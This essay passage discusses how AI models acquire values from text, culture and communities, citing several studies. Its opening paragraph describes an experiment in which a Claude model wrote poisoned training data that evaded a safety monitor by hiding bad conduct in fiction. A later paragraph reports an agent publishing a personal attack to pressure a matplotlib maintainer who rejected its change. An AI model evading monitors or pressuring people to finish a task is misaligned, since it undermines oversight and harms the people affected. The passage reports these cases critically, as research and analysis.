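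A hostile author can exploit such gaps. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave but would get past a safety monitor like those Anthropic uses. The Claude model could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad conduct in fiction and role-play. The experiment doesn't show how common such data is, because ordinary training data doesn't come from an author who can practise against the monitor. But fiction seems able to teach bad values as well as the good ones in Anthropic's stories, and a monitor that checks each text for harmful content may miss what the text teaches.

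### Whose culture?

Human text doesn't represent all people equally. People who write a lot online have more influence on it than people who don't, and some languages have far more text than others. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions from international values surveys with the answers of people around the world. All five models' answers were most like those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

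When the researchers asked the models to answer as someone from a particular country, the three newest came closer to that country's real answers in 71% to 81% of cases. So these models had learned something about other cultures' values but didn't use it unless asked. The newest model tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and current models may lean differently. Survey answers also don't show how a model would act.

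A constitution makes the choice of values more visible, since anyone can read it and object to it. The choice still isn't neutral, because a company's staff decide what the constitution contains. If Leibo and colleagues are right that moral disagreements are fundamental, better drafting won't produce a version that every society accepts.

Oliveira and colleagues think a universal moral code for AI may be impossible. They propose that an AI learn the values of whichever community it works in, and keep learning as those values change. They want it to learn from what people do, as a child does, instead of from their answers to moral questions. This would avoid some of the bias in written text, since people who rarely write still show their values when they share food or keep promises. But members of a community differ, as the onion-soup players did, so an AI tuned to the average could misjudge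 most of the people it met.

An AI that adopts the values of the culture around it also adopts that culture's moral errors. Supporters of reward learning have long complained that an AI that imitates people inherits their mistakes. Silver and Sutton's example of an AI trained on the physics of 300 years ago applies equally well to ethics, because the writing of a slaveholding society would include many defences of slavery.

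Using a reward doesn't easily solve this problem, though, because we can't test whether slavery is wrong by experiment, as we can a theory of motion. A reward based on people's health or satisfaction would capture some of the suffering, but only if the designer counted enslaved people, and the society disputed whether they should count. Human writing at least includes the arguments of people who opposed slavery, some of them formerly enslaved. A model might be able to take part in such criticism if it learns how people criticise their own customs, but not if it copies the majority.

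### Joining a community

Human children learn values partly by belonging to a group, so an AI might do the same. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested a simple version of this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired language-model agents from a group and had each agent pick a name from a list. Both agents gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. A large enough minority that stuck to another name could then change the convention.

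This shows that language models can form conventions without a leader, but these agents benefited from agreeing and gave up nothing to do so. The convention existed only in their short memories, since the models themselves didn't change. Like NormGym, the experiment didn't test whether an agent would keep following a norm once doing so put it at a disadvantage.

Anthropic describes an AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that is partly maintained by volunteers. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. A human newcomer who did this would probably lose the respect of people whose help they needed. The agent had no such relationships to protect, and it treated the maintainer's disapproval as an obstacle to its task.

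An agent could have more at stake if it kept one identity for years, remembered how it had treated people, and depended on their trust for access to tools and interesting work. But it might then behave well only to keep that access.

An agent that learns its values from a community also learns from the community's worst members. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users who talked to it, and withdrew it within a day after users got it to post racist abuse. A developer who wanted an agent to learn values from the people around it would have to choose those people, much as parents try to choose whom their young children spend time with.
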